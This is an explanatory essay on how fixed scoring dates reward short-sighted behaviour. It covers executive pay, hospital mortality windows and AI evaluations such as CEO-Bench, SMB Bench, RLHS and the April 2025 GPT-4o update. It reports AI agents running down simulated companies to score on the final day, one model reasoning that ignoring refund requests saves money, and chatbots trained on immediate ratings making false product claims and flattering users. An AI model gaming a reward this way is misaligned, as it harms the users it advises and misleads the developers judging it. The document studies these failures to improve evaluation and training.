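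4 + 100π − 6(1 − π)/1.02.

Companies in the model pay out all their earnings, so the 4 is paid immediately as a dividend. The second term is the higher price of the shares sold, and the third is next quarter's loss on the shares kept. The total is positive if π is above about 1.8%, so selling one share in fifty is enough to make a bad deal attractive.

The gain is the same if investors trust the manager not to borrow, because borrowing still raises their estimate of natural earnings by 4. So a promise to stop is not credible. If no manager could borrow, the company would be worth about 5,000 and shareholders, including the manager, would be better off. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

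In the full model, the manager chooses how much to borrow, and each extra unit costs more than the last. If c(b) is next quarter's cost of borrowing b, r is the discount rate and α is the share of a surprise that investors expect to last, the manager borrows until

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r].

The left side is the cost of the last unit borrowed. If the manager never sells (π = 0), this cost equals 1 + r, the ordinary cost of waiting a quarter, and the manager makes no bad deals.

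The problem also disappears if investors can see the borrowing. They would ignore the extra 4 and mark the shares down for the coming 6, so the manager would lose on shares sold as well as on shares kept. If earnings are visible but don't help predict future earnings (α = 0), the problem shrinks but remains. The manager can still pass the cost to whoever buys the shares, but in the example would have to sell about a third of his or her holding for the deal to pay. Stein suggests that this is why investors let young technology companies lose money for years, since investors can learn little from current earnings about a product that doesn't exist yet.

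In the model, short-sightedness is hard to detect because the spending most at risk is the spending that accounts don't show separately. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, but this would also happen if short-sighted executives approved only exceptionally profitable projects. The rise is therefore weak evidence for the economist Michael Jensen's view that executives have no reason to cut back.

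Stein offers one suggestive case. The chip maker Analog Devices funded small technology firms whose losses didn't appear in its own profits until an accounting change in 1985. Its spending on them fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then partly recovered to $6.1 million, while its in-house research kept growing. The case covers only one company, and it reported the new costs on a separate line, which should have made it easier for investors to allow for them.

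### What happens when shares vest

A better test needs executives who care more about the share price in some quarters than in others, for reasons unrelated to the state of the business. Comparing quarters with and without share sales won't work, because an executive who has seen bad news may both sell shares and cut investment.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, used vesting dates instead. Companies pay executives partly in shares and options that they can't sell or exercise until a set date, when the award "vests". Boards usually fix these dates several years ahead, so bad news this quarter is unlikely to be why shares vest this quarter.

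The study used 26,724 quarterly records from US companies and compared each company with itself at other times. When the value of vesting awards was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more in shares, and growth in research and capital spending fell by 0.2% of the company's assets a year. That is 11% of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company.

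In these quarters, companies were also more likely to issue good news about future earnings, and the executives' sales clustered just after these announcements. The effect on investment may be modest because executives still have a lot to lose. On average they held $5.7 million in unvested awards, compared with $0.8 million vesting in a given quarter.

Edmans and colleagues still found the link between vesting and lower investment when they used only awards made at least two years earlier. Few boards can predict a weak quarter that far ahead, so it is unlikely that they had timed the awards to vest when they expected fewer good investments. The link also held for awards that depended only on time, where executives could not have triggered the vesting by cutting investment to reach a profit target.

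It is harder to tell whether the cuts did any harm, since executives who normally overspend might have been cutting waste. Edmans and colleagues found no improvement in other costs or in sales growth, which is indirect evidence against a general efficiency drive. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, acknowledges that it is difficult to show that such actions reduce a company's long-term value.

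The study is good evidence that a known date changes investment, but weaker evidence that the change is front-loading. The $1.8 million is also based on spending that companies report, so it would not include cuts that investors can't see, which Stein's model predicts are the largest.

### Patients who survive until day 31

Regulators and insurers often judge hospitals by the share of patients who die within 30 days of surgery. *Appeals on CABG Surgery Measures* (Winkler, Lyzenga and colleagues, 2015) records doctors' objections to using this measure for heart bypass operations. One objection was that a team could keep a dying patient on life support until day 31 and then switch to comfort care. If this were common, deaths should jump just after day 30.

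In *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day...* (2019), Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues looked for a jump in deaths after day 30 among 1.7 million surgical admissions at 158 US hospitals. They compared deaths on days 26 to 30 with deaths on days 31 to 35 and found no significant increase at any hospital.

The hospital-by-hospital result is much weaker than it sounds. Because they ran so many tests, Qiu and colleagues required a p-value of 0.00029 or less to flag a hospital. But if each test compared five daily death rates with five others, as their description suggests, the p-value could never fall below about 0.004, even if all five later days were worse than all five earlier ones, so no hospital could have been flagged. Their survival curve for all the hospitals combined is more informative. It shows no visible drop at day 30, which makes widespread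 gaming unlikely but doesn't rule out gaming at a few hospitals.

Other findings are mixed. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2017 study of bypass patients in New York and Massachusetts that also found no rise in deaths just after day 30. That study is more relevant because it tested whether public reporting of 30-day deaths had delayed the withdrawal of life support. An earlier analysis of 595,089 US heart-surgery admissions found an abrupt rise in deaths around day 30 with no obvious medical cause. But its 95% interval for the date of the change ran from day 20 to day 35, so the 30-day cut-off may not explain the rise.

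Hospitals can also improve their figures in ways that don't show up at day 31. Qiu and colleagues report that some high-risk patients were unable to get surgery after New York published individual surgeons' death rates.

In the clearest known case of prolonging treatment to reach a scoring date, the scoring window was one year. ProPublica's *Audio shows hospital kept vegetative patient on life support to boost survival rates* describes a man who never woke up after a heart transplant in Newark, New Jersey, in September 2018. In a recorded meeting the following April, the programme's director said the team needed to keep him alive until at least 30 June, the date of the next national report. The director also advised against offering his family the option of comfort care until September, a year after the transplant.

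Six of the programme's 38 heart transplant patients from 2018 had already died within a year, which put one-year survival at 84.2%. A seventh death would have lowered that to 81.6%. The director called the plan unethical but argued the programme would save nobody if regulators shut it down. The hospital said selected excerpts could distort the intent of complex medical discussions.

A single death could matter a great deal to a programme with so few patients, which gave the team a much stronger motive than a large surgical department would have. The low score may also have reflected real problems with care. ProPublica's *Federal regulators Newark Beth Israel put patients in immediate jeopardy* says that inspectors' findings may help explain the fall in survival.

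One remedy is to keep the window open for patients who are still in hospital. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' bypass measure counts any death before discharge, however late, as well as deaths elsewhere within 30 days. This removes the reward for waiting until day 31 in the same hospital. But a hospital might still benefit from moving a patient to another facility. Hospitals differ in their access to such facilities, and Winkler and colleagues quote a defence of the fixed 30-day window based on that difference.

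In 2022, the US transplant network replaced its single one-year measure with two, according to *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance metrics* (Malamon, Ho and colleagues, 2023). One covers the first 90 days after a transplant, and the other covers the rest of the year for patients who reach day 90. Delaying a failure from day 89 to day 91 now only moves it from one measure to the other, but delaying it from day 364 to day 366 still keeps it out of both.

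A longer window doesn't always change the verdict. Mittel, Kim and colleagues (2022) extended the mortality window for bypass surgery in New York from 30 to 90 days and found that assessments of hospital quality did not change (*Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality*).

### Paying later and taking pay back

Companies can respond to front-loading by deferring pay until more of the results are known, or by using a clawback, which lets them recover a bonus if the results later turn bad. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014) studies proposals to make both compulsory in finance, where a bank can count new loans immediately but learns only gradually how carefully its staff chose them.

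Waiting gives the employer better information, but employees value late pay less. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, analyse this trade-off in general. A simple case shows how it works. Suppose careful lending costs a loan officer effort worth 10, and the bank will pay a bonus in year t if the loans still look good. Let q be a careless officer's chance of earning the bonus divided by a careful officer's chance. If each year of delay makes a bonus of the same value to the officer 10% more expensive for the bank, the cheapest bonus that makes care worthwhile has an expected cost of

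10 × 1.1^t / (1 − q).

If q is 0.8 after one year, 0.4 after three and 0.35 after five, the cost is 55, 22 and 25 respectively, so the bank should wait three years. By then most of the bad loans are apparent, and two more years would add too little information to justify the delay.

A bonus for early success can reward the wrong choice. In an example from the working version of *Only Time Will Tell* (Inderst and Opp, 2019), the wrong action succeeds half the time in every period, while the right one starts badly and improves. If the right action's chance of success in period t is 1 − 0.8^t, it rises from 20% in the first period to 59% in the fourth. A success in any of the first three periods is therefore evidence that the agent chose the wrong action.

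Deferred pay still has a scoring date. The awards that Edmans and colleagues studied were already deferred, and most such awards take three to five years to vest in full. Investment still fell when the awards vested. If vesting were spread over more dates, less money would depend on each one.

Edmans and colleagues cite two studies on the timing of executive pay. Ladika and Sautner found that investment fell after a new accounting rule led some companies to let options vest earlier. Flammer and Bansal found that shareholder proposals for more long-term pay improved companies' long-run performance. Both studies support deferring pay, but neither tests clawbacks. A clawback may be harder to enforce than deferral because the company has to recover money it has already paid, possibly from someone who has left.

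### Without shares or a career

Stein's manager owns shares and reasons about what investors will believe, but a trained AI system can become short-sighted without doing either. Training that rewards results only up to a certain date will tend to reinforce whatever raised those results, including actions that do harm later. Pardo and colleagues' one-legged robot threw itself forward at the end of its run, and an AI agent judged on a company's final cash balance can score higher by winding the company down.

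Correcting the scores for expected borrowing fails for the same reason as in Stein's model, because adjusting every score by the same amount leaves the borrower ahead. Hidden action applies less well to AI systems, since a developer can record everything a system does, while investors can't do that with a manager. But the record helps only if someone can recognise which actions will hurt later results.

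An employer has to compensate an impatient executive for waiting, but an AI system needs no such compensation. The delay falls on the developer, who has to wait for the later results before using them in training.

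## A startup graded on its cash on day 500

Princeton researchers released *CEO-Bench* in June 2026 and revised it in July. In this benchmark, an AI agent spends 500 simulated days running NovaMind, an invented company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent's score is the cash the company holds on day 500. If the balance ever drops below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

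Many of the agent's decisions cost money now and bring in more later, or the reverse. Research projects take an unpredictable amount of time. Customers pay every 30 days, and on that day each one weighs the product against its price and may cancel. Unhappy customers damage the company's reputation, so new ones arrive more slowly. Ads in the product bring in money every day but make it worse to use. Competitors keep improving, so a company that stops developing its product tends to lose customers.

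Each of the 16 models had three runs, all from the same random seed, and the published ranking uses each model's best run.

### Cash-rich companies with no customers

| Rank | Model | Closing cash, best run | Bankrupt runs | Customers in best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | $12.63M | 1 of 3 | Kept some into the final week |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31M | 2 of 3 | None by day 420 |
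| 3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40M | 1 of 3 | Fell to zero midway |
| 4 | Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37M | 0 of 3 | Not reported |
| 12 | GPT-5.5 | $0.03M | 2 of 3 | Not reported |

Only the top three finished with more cash than they started with. A fixed set of rules that used no language model ended with $15.76 million, more than any of them. But the designers had picked those rules as the best of 24 versions on the same seed, which gave the rules an advantage.

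GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million partway through one run, more than twice Opus's final balance. Its best completed run, which may have been a different one, ended with about $33,000. An evaluator who stopped the run near its peak would probably have ranked GPT-5.5 close to the top.

The ranking depends on which run is scored as well as the date. Sol went bankrupt at around day 190 in its other two runs. If the ranking used each model's middle run instead of its best, Sol would drop below the eight models that survived at least twice. Results also changed a lot between versions of the study. In the June figures, given in a Chinese news report, 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), neither of Fable's two runs went bankrupt, and the better one ended with $47.1 million.

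### What a buyer might pay for the customers

The startup's cash on day 500 doesn't include whatever a buyer would pay for its customers. *CEO-Bench* doesn't estimate that amount, but it includes a program that Fable wrote on day 469 of its best run to forecast the run's final weeks. The estimate below is an inference from that program's numbers.

Fable had 7,061 customers, who owed an average of $167 a month. After a 2% allowance for slippage, each renewal brought in about $163. The computing for that customer cost about $150 a month, and advertisements added between $2 and $3, which left roughly $16. In its central forecast, Fable assumed that 85% of customers would renew each month. A customer was therefore worth

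16.2 × (0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³ + …) ≈ $92.

The same forecast implies that about 5,750 customers would remain at the end, together worth about $0.5 million before support and server costs. At the level of support Fable was buying on day 469, the business would have lost money, and the customers would have been worth nothing unless the new owner raised prices or cut costs.

Counting customers would add at most about 4% to the value of Fable's company, which already ranked first on cash. Sol's and Opus's companies had no customers. Qwen's company could overtake Opus's only if its customers were worth more than $2 million. But if Sol had finished $300,000 ahead of Fable instead of $1.3 million behind, the cash ranking would have put Sol's company first, even though a buyer might have preferred Fable's for its customers.

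The order could change much more easily lower in the ranking. The models in 5th to 12th place finished within $42,000 of one another. At $92 per customer, about 460 extra customers would lift the 12th-place model above the 5th.

### Winding down, or just losing customers

Fable's program looks like a plan for closing a business. It assumed no new customers and set aside almost nothing for advertising or product development. Spending on support and reliability would fall from $35,000 a week to $7,000 over five weeks, while the number of customers fell by only about a fifth. Fable also planned around customers' renewal dates. In week 70, when only 325 customers were due to pay, the product would run on a cheaper AI model, and the program assumed 92% of those 325 would leave.

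All of this makes sense for an agent that knows payments after day 500 won't count. But a company whose customers barely cover the cost of serving them might reasonably cut back at any time.

The end date explains the other two less well. Sol had no customers left 80 days before the end, when each could still have made at least two payments. If those customers were profitable, losing them lowered Sol's score. Opus lost its customers even earlier. Its own analysis on day 231 shows that about 85% of the roughly 16,000 customers due to renew in one week had cancelled. Cancellations on that scale suggest that customers no longer wanted the product at its price, although the designers describe Opus as moving from growth to harvesting.

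*CEO-Bench* doesn't test whether the known end date caused any of this. The designers could test it by giving some agents a later end date, but they would need many more than three runs per model.

The designers also tried a 50-day version, telling agents to maximise cash over that period, and no model finished with more than its starting $1 million. They conclude that most models are weak at pursuing short-term goals too. In the 500-day version, Fable's cash in its best run had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30 because it was spending on acquiring customers and developing the product. An agent with only 50 days has much less reason to invest like this, but the designers don't report whether agents invested less in the shorter version.

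With a very short window, the best strategy may be to do almost nothing. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three AI models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money when the test closed. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. A 77-hour window mostly measures how little an agent spends, because few new businesses recover their launch costs in three days.

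### A jump in the last round

A simpler experiment gives more direct evidence that agents behave differently in a period they know is the last. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, had groups of four AI agents draw from a shared store of materials for eight rounds. Each agent could take up to 36 units a round. The store then partly refilled, and did so faster if the group had taken less than half of what was there.

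In one condition, agents used up their materials each round and carried nothing over. In another, the materials went into a personal reserve that started at 50 units and lost 20 units each round. An agent whose reserve ran out left the game for good. To last all eight rounds, an agent had to take an average of at least 13.75 units a round. Other agents got only the basic story, with no explanation of what happened to the materials they took.

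| Model | Last-round jump, nothing carried over | Last-round jump, with a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +17.7 (standard error 1.1) | +6.0 (0.6) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +9.2 (1.6) | +0.6 (2.7) |

The jump is how many more units agents took in the last round than the same agents averaged in the middle of the game. With a reserve, Claude's jump was about two-thirds smaller and Llama's almost disappeared. Amazon's Nova Pro behaved differently. Its agents took less and less as the rounds passed when nothing carried over, and more and more when they had a reserve.

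Claude's jump is too large to be luck, even though the standard errors are somewhat too small because they treat agents in the same group as independent. An obvious explanation is that agents in the story hold back so that the store can refill, and nobody will need the store after round eight.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how to prevent the jump. The reserve carried over between rounds, but it stopped mattering when the game ended, so it wasn't a closing value. The agents with a reserve also had more arithmetic to do, saw their balance every round and could be eliminated. Downes and colleagues recommend a version that shows the balance but eliminates nobody. They also found the last-round pattern in an exploratory analysis.

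The agents also had no real conflict, because the simulator granted every request in full and what one agent took never affected another's result. A useful follow-up would let the store run out and hide the number of rounds from half the groups.

### What a last-week sprint would earn

How much an agent can gain from a sprint at the end depends on what the score counts on the last day. Four simulated businesses use different rules:

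- Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has an agent run a vending machine business for a year and counts only the bank balance.
- *CEO-Bench* counts only cash.
- CEO Arena, from Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Arena*, puts eight companies in one market for 500 days. It counts cash plus what the remaining stock would fetch in a liquidation.
- SMB Bench, from Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, has an agent buy fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler for 90 days. It values stock at cost but writes off whatever won't sell before it spoils. It also subtracts a reserve for customers driven away, equal to 30% of the price of the orders they are expected not to place over the next 28 days.

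Suppose a shop enters the last scored week with stock that cost $1,000. At normal prices, the stock would sell evenly over four weeks for $1,500. The shop could instead clear all of it this week for $750. It could also save $200 by neglecting its customers, as the manager in Stein's model might. Those customers would then buy $1,000 less over the following four weeks.

| Closing rule | Change in score from clearing stock | Change in score from neglecting customers |
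|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | +$375 | +$200 |
| CEO-Bench | No stock to clear | +$200 |
| CEO Arena, if stock liquidates at 60% of cost | −$75 | +$200 |
| SMB Bench | −$375 | −$100 |
| True effect on the shop | −$750 | −$133 |

For example, the shop would take in $375 this week at normal prices and $750 in a clearance, and the bank-balance rule gives unsold stock no value. In CEO Arena, the clearance pays off only if the liquidation value of the unsold stock is below half of its cost. The calculation of the true effects assumes that the shop would have sold all its stock and that it loses its usual one-third margin on the sales it misses.

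According to Epoch AI, Vending-Bench 2's single headline measure is the closing balance, averaged over five runs. GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515, more than $4,000 ahead of the next model. It started with $500, so it made an average of about $290 a week. Doubling that in the last week would have raised its final balance by only about 2%.

A longer scoring window doesn't help if the simulation never penalizes the harm. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in a competitive version of the vending test, Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In one run, Opus reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty, and that reasoning would apply in the last week as much as in the first.

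For *CEO-Bench*, Fable's program allows a rough estimate of how much a last-week sprint could gain. Cutting support spending from $35,000 to $7,000 that week saves $28,000. Running the product on the cheaper AI model saves about $3 per customer per day, or $120,000 over the week for 5,750 customers. Customers can leave only on their payment date, so anyone who has already made their last payment before day 500 can't lower the score by leaving. The sprint would gain at most about $150,000, or 1.2% of Fable's closing cash, minus any payments lost that week. This is far too little to close the $1.3 million gap between Fable and Sol. Winding down over months could gain more, because the company could also stop paying for development.

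CEO Arena removes most of the reward for dumping stock but leaves the reward for cutting investment. A large research project typically takes 45 to 150 days, depending on its size. A company that starts one of the slowest projects after day 350 will probably pay for it without any benefit to its score. Spending on customer support also affects later demand, and demand after day 500 doesn't count toward the score.

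When Yan and colleagues removed the stock value from all 216 company results, the ranking stayed the same, with GPT-6 Astra first and GPT-5.6 Sol second. Stock therefore made little difference to the scores, but the rule that counts it may still be necessary, because agents judged on cash alone might have sold off their stock before the end.

SMB Bench is the only one of the four that penalizes losing customers. Suppose a restaurant orders 100 units a day at $1.50 each, the wholesale price is $1, and the wholesaler is 10 units short every day. The wholesaler can buy the missing units locally at about 2.54 times the wholesale price and lose $1.04 on each, or it can leave the order short and pay 5% compensation, which is 7.5 cents per missing unit. Leaving the order short every day of the last week saves about $68.

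The reserve then charges 45 cents for each unit the restaurant is expected not to order over the next 28 days. The saving disappears if orders fall by 150 units, or about 5%. In the simulation, three weeks of shortfalls at this rate reduced a customer's orders by two-thirds, so one week could easily reduce them by more than 5%. A sprint might still be profitable if the reserve leaves out customers who haven't reacted by the last day, or if customers stay away much longer than 28 days.

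### Noticing the harm without preventing it

An agent that neglects its customers may be trying to raise its score, or it may be bad at running a business. Researchers can use SMB Bench to tell which, by going back to any morning of a run and trying a different decision.

Bansal and colleagues examined 323 runs by nine models in which customers reacted to short deliveries by ordering less. In 69 of them, the model wrote that its own shortfalls had caused the drop in orders, but in only 12 of those did it then protect all six of its regular customers within three days. Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 runs and never protected all six customers that quickly. On day 33 of another run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand, and it didn't turn on protection until day 71.

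The models also failed to follow their own forecasts. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down how much it expected to sell, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row, but it kept ordering too little and ran out on nine of the next ten days.

These omissions lowered the models' scores. Bansal and colleagues replayed 50 episodes in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written that it should order more but hadn't, and this time they placed the orders. The result for the quarter improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. An agent gaming the closing date would have taken that profit, so poor follow-through explains the omissions better. Buying less was generally a mistake too, since each model tended to earn less in runs where it bought less.

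Some of the increases in order protection that looked like responses to customer losses had other causes. Claude Fable 5.1 increased the share of orders it protected by 13 percentage points after day 14 in runs where customers reacted to shortfalls, but by 26 points in ordinary runs, where they didn't. None of the nine models clearly increased protection more when customers reacted. Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had little room to do so because they were already protecting nearly all orders by day 14.

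Training can improve a model's follow-through without much changing which problems it detects. Bansal and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by having it continue from situations recorded in earlier runs, then tested it on a business it had never seen. After training, it withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per run, down from 5.8, and 8% of runs lost more than $10,000, down from 25%. Its ability to recognise that empty shelves were hiding demand barely changed, at 84.7% before and 85.6% after. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could be due to chance. Keeping its promises to customers was expensive because the model still stocked too little and had to buy the missing goods at emergency prices.

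## Advice chatbots rated before and after the outcome is known

If the simulated wholesaler lets its customers down, it loses orders within weeks. But a person who asks a chatbot about a purchase or a quarrel usually rates the answer before acting on it, much as students rated their calculus professors before taking the later courses.

These ratings can also be used to train the chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers typically use those judgements to train a second model that predicts which answers people will like. They then train the first model to give answers with higher predicted ratings. If people rate the advice at the end of the conversation, the scoring window closes before any of its results are known.

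### A shop where only the chatbot can see the products

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers in three simulated settings: an online shop, a restaurant guide and a course catalogue. In each conversation, the customer chooses between three options, such as televisions, and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. A table lists the price and eight other features of each option, with some features marked as unspecified. The chatbot can see the whole table, but the customer has to ask the chatbot what it contains.

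The researchers measured how well each customer did with a score they call true utility:

- A customer who buys nothing scores 0.
- A customer whose purchase doesn't meet the requirement scores −1.
- Any other customer scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid.

If the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438, a customer who buys it scores 1, and a customer who pays $1,860 for another suitable one scores 0.77.

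A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers during training. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and said which shop had given better service. Only in the "partial hindsight" version was it told, before giving this verdict, whether its purchase met the requirement. In the immediate version, it judged the service without that information. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each task and used them to train two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

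Chatbots trained on immediate ratings pleased customers but misled them. With one training method, Llama-2-7B reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true utility of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the customers had bought something that didn't meet their requirement. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When trained with partial hindsight, the same model had an average true utility of 0.18. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern.

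### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the version trained on immediate verdicts and ten used the version trained with partial hindsight. Participants asked about the feature they needed or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

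| Measure | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The conventionally trained version's lead on the first rating is well within the noise. With 100 people per version and the spread of ratings in the study, the standard error is about 0.14, almost three times the lead. The two versions effectively tied, so this is weak evidence of a ranking reversal and much better evidence that the first rating couldn't be used to identify the better advisor. After the outcome, the conventionally trained version trailed by 1.06 points, more than five standard errors.

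Those standard errors are somewhat too small, because the chatbots' replies were written in advance and people in the same scenario could see the same ones. The results depend on ten scenarios more than on 200 separate conversations. But the version trained with hindsight was consistently ahead across scenarios, so one or two unusual scenarios probably don't explain its lead.

For the version trained with hindsight, people who gave higher first ratings tended to have higher true utility. The study found no significant relationship for the other version. These results make sense if customers can judge advice well when the facts they hear are true.

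Participants in this study learned the "later" outcome within minutes, from a message on a screen. They typically finished the study in about five minutes and never owned a television as part of it. The study shows how people's ratings change when they learn the facts, but not how they would feel after months of use.

### Why a simulated outcome is harder to inflate

A customer who rates advice before acting on it has to predict how things will turn out, and the advisor can influence that prediction. Suppose the table doesn't give the resolution of a cheap television, and one in five such televisions has 8K. Count a suitable purchase as 1 and an unsuitable one as −1. If the customer leaves the conversation believing there is a probability b that the television is suitable, they expect a result of

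b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1.

A chatbot that convinces the customer that b is 0.9 leads them to expect a payoff of 0.8 from the purchase. If it gives the honest figure of 0.2, the customer expects −0.6, so they buy nothing and get 0. If customers rate the chatbot by the payoff they expect, training will favour exaggeration.

Now suppose a simulator draws the outcome before the customer gives a rating. If it correctly makes one in five of these televisions suitable, the exaggeration gives an average result of −0.6 and honesty still gives 0, so training now favours honesty.

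Liang and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. The advisor's words can affect both what the customer does and what the customer expects to happen, and an immediate rating depends on both. If the simulator has no access to the conversation, the outcome it produces depends only on what the customer does, so the advisor can improve that outcome only by leading the customer to a better choice.

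A chatbot can still influence its rating, because the judge considers the conversation as well as the outcome. If two chatbots lead a customer to the same purchase, the more flattering one may get the higher rating.

### When the simulator is wrong

The advisor can't change the simulator's errors, but it can learn to exploit them. Liang and colleagues argue that it has no incentive to distort the errors, because they don't depend on what it tells the user. But suppose the simulator makes 60% of the cheap televisions suitable when the true figure is 20%. Each sale then earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in training, while honest advice leads to no sale and earns 0. The advisor again gains by exaggerating, even though each sale actually leaves the customer 0.6 worse off on average.

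Errors that vary randomly from one simulation to the next tend to average out over thousands of conversations, but persistent errors remain, and they matter more when the advisor has many options to choose from. Suppose ten recommendations are equally good, and the simulator's errors about them are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the recommendation that looks best will be overrated by about 1.5.

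The simulator may also share the advisor's mistakes. Liang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to simulate the outcomes of its own advice. Its true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the larger model was the simulator and −0.71 with immediate verdicts. This result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the product table settled whether a purchase was suitable, and no such table exists for most advice about health or careers. If a model wrongly predicts that a supplement is safe, a simulator built on the same model will probably show users taking it without harm, and training will reinforce the mistake.

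A simulator also needs to predict how people will act and what they will like. Liang and colleagues checked this by giving each of ten training scenarios to 30 people. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to be reassuring, since a simulator that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about once in 20 attempts.

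*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) offers a more demanding check on descriptions of users, which can look reasonable but leave out what drives the users' behaviour. Its method uses a description to simulate a conversation, compares the result with what the real user did, and revises the description. This could make simulated customers more realistic, but it compares behaviour within conversations, and an advice simulator also has to simulate the later consequences of the advice accurately.

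### When the simulation stops too early

Liang and colleagues also calculate how much difference stopping early can make. If each period's result lies between a worst value L and a best value M, and d is the discount factor, stopping after n periods changes the gap between two advisors by at most

dⁿ(M − L)/(1 − d).

This limit shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a long enough simulation will rank any two advisors correctly unless they are exactly tied, but the necessary length can be impractical. The monthly results of the factory advisors in the first section ranged from −5 to 10. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, A leads by about 47 after six months, but the limit is about 1,412, so an evaluator can't use the formula to rule out a reversal. B overtakes A in month 11, but its lead doesn't exceed the limit until month 97. An evaluator relying on the formula alone couldn't be sure before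 then that B would stay ahead.

A simulation can also leave out part of the outcome, however long it runs. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The $950 and $770 dishwashers both have them, and the table doesn't say whether the third does. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 dishwasher was suitable. The customer bought it and would have learned afterwards that it had adjustable racks, but not that they had overpaid by $180.

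A similar problem arises with customers who buy nothing, because they learn nothing new from partial hindsight. If a chatbot wrongly says no product is suitable, the customer scores 0 instead of a possible 1 and never finds out. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle hindsight", which reveals everything. It would expose both failures, but nobody has the complete table outside a simulation.

Some later work has used hindsight to train advisors for AI agents. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), a teacher model writes the advice that would have helped an agent most, and a small advisor learns to give such advice from the task description alone. The training uses agents' actual failures, so it doesn't rely on a simulator that could be wrong. But unlike an agent, which can retry a task with better advice, a person can't repeat a career decision to see which advice would have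 worked. For chatbots that advise people, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) still lists training on users' long-term outcomes as future work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how user ratings helped make ChatGPT worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

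According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before release, the update's results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

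By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But the episode is only weak evidence that users liked the model at first and turned against it later. OpenAI didn't publish ratings from the same people at different dates, and the millions who received the update may have differed from the small trial group. The problem was also clear within days. A direct test for sycophancy might have caught it before release without a longer scoring window.

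OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when it used feedback. It didn't repeat that promise in its longer account on 2 May, which concentrated on release checks. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to those checks and would block a release over personality problems even if user trials looked good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. These commitments address the failures in April, but OpenAI gave no evidence in either account that they worked.

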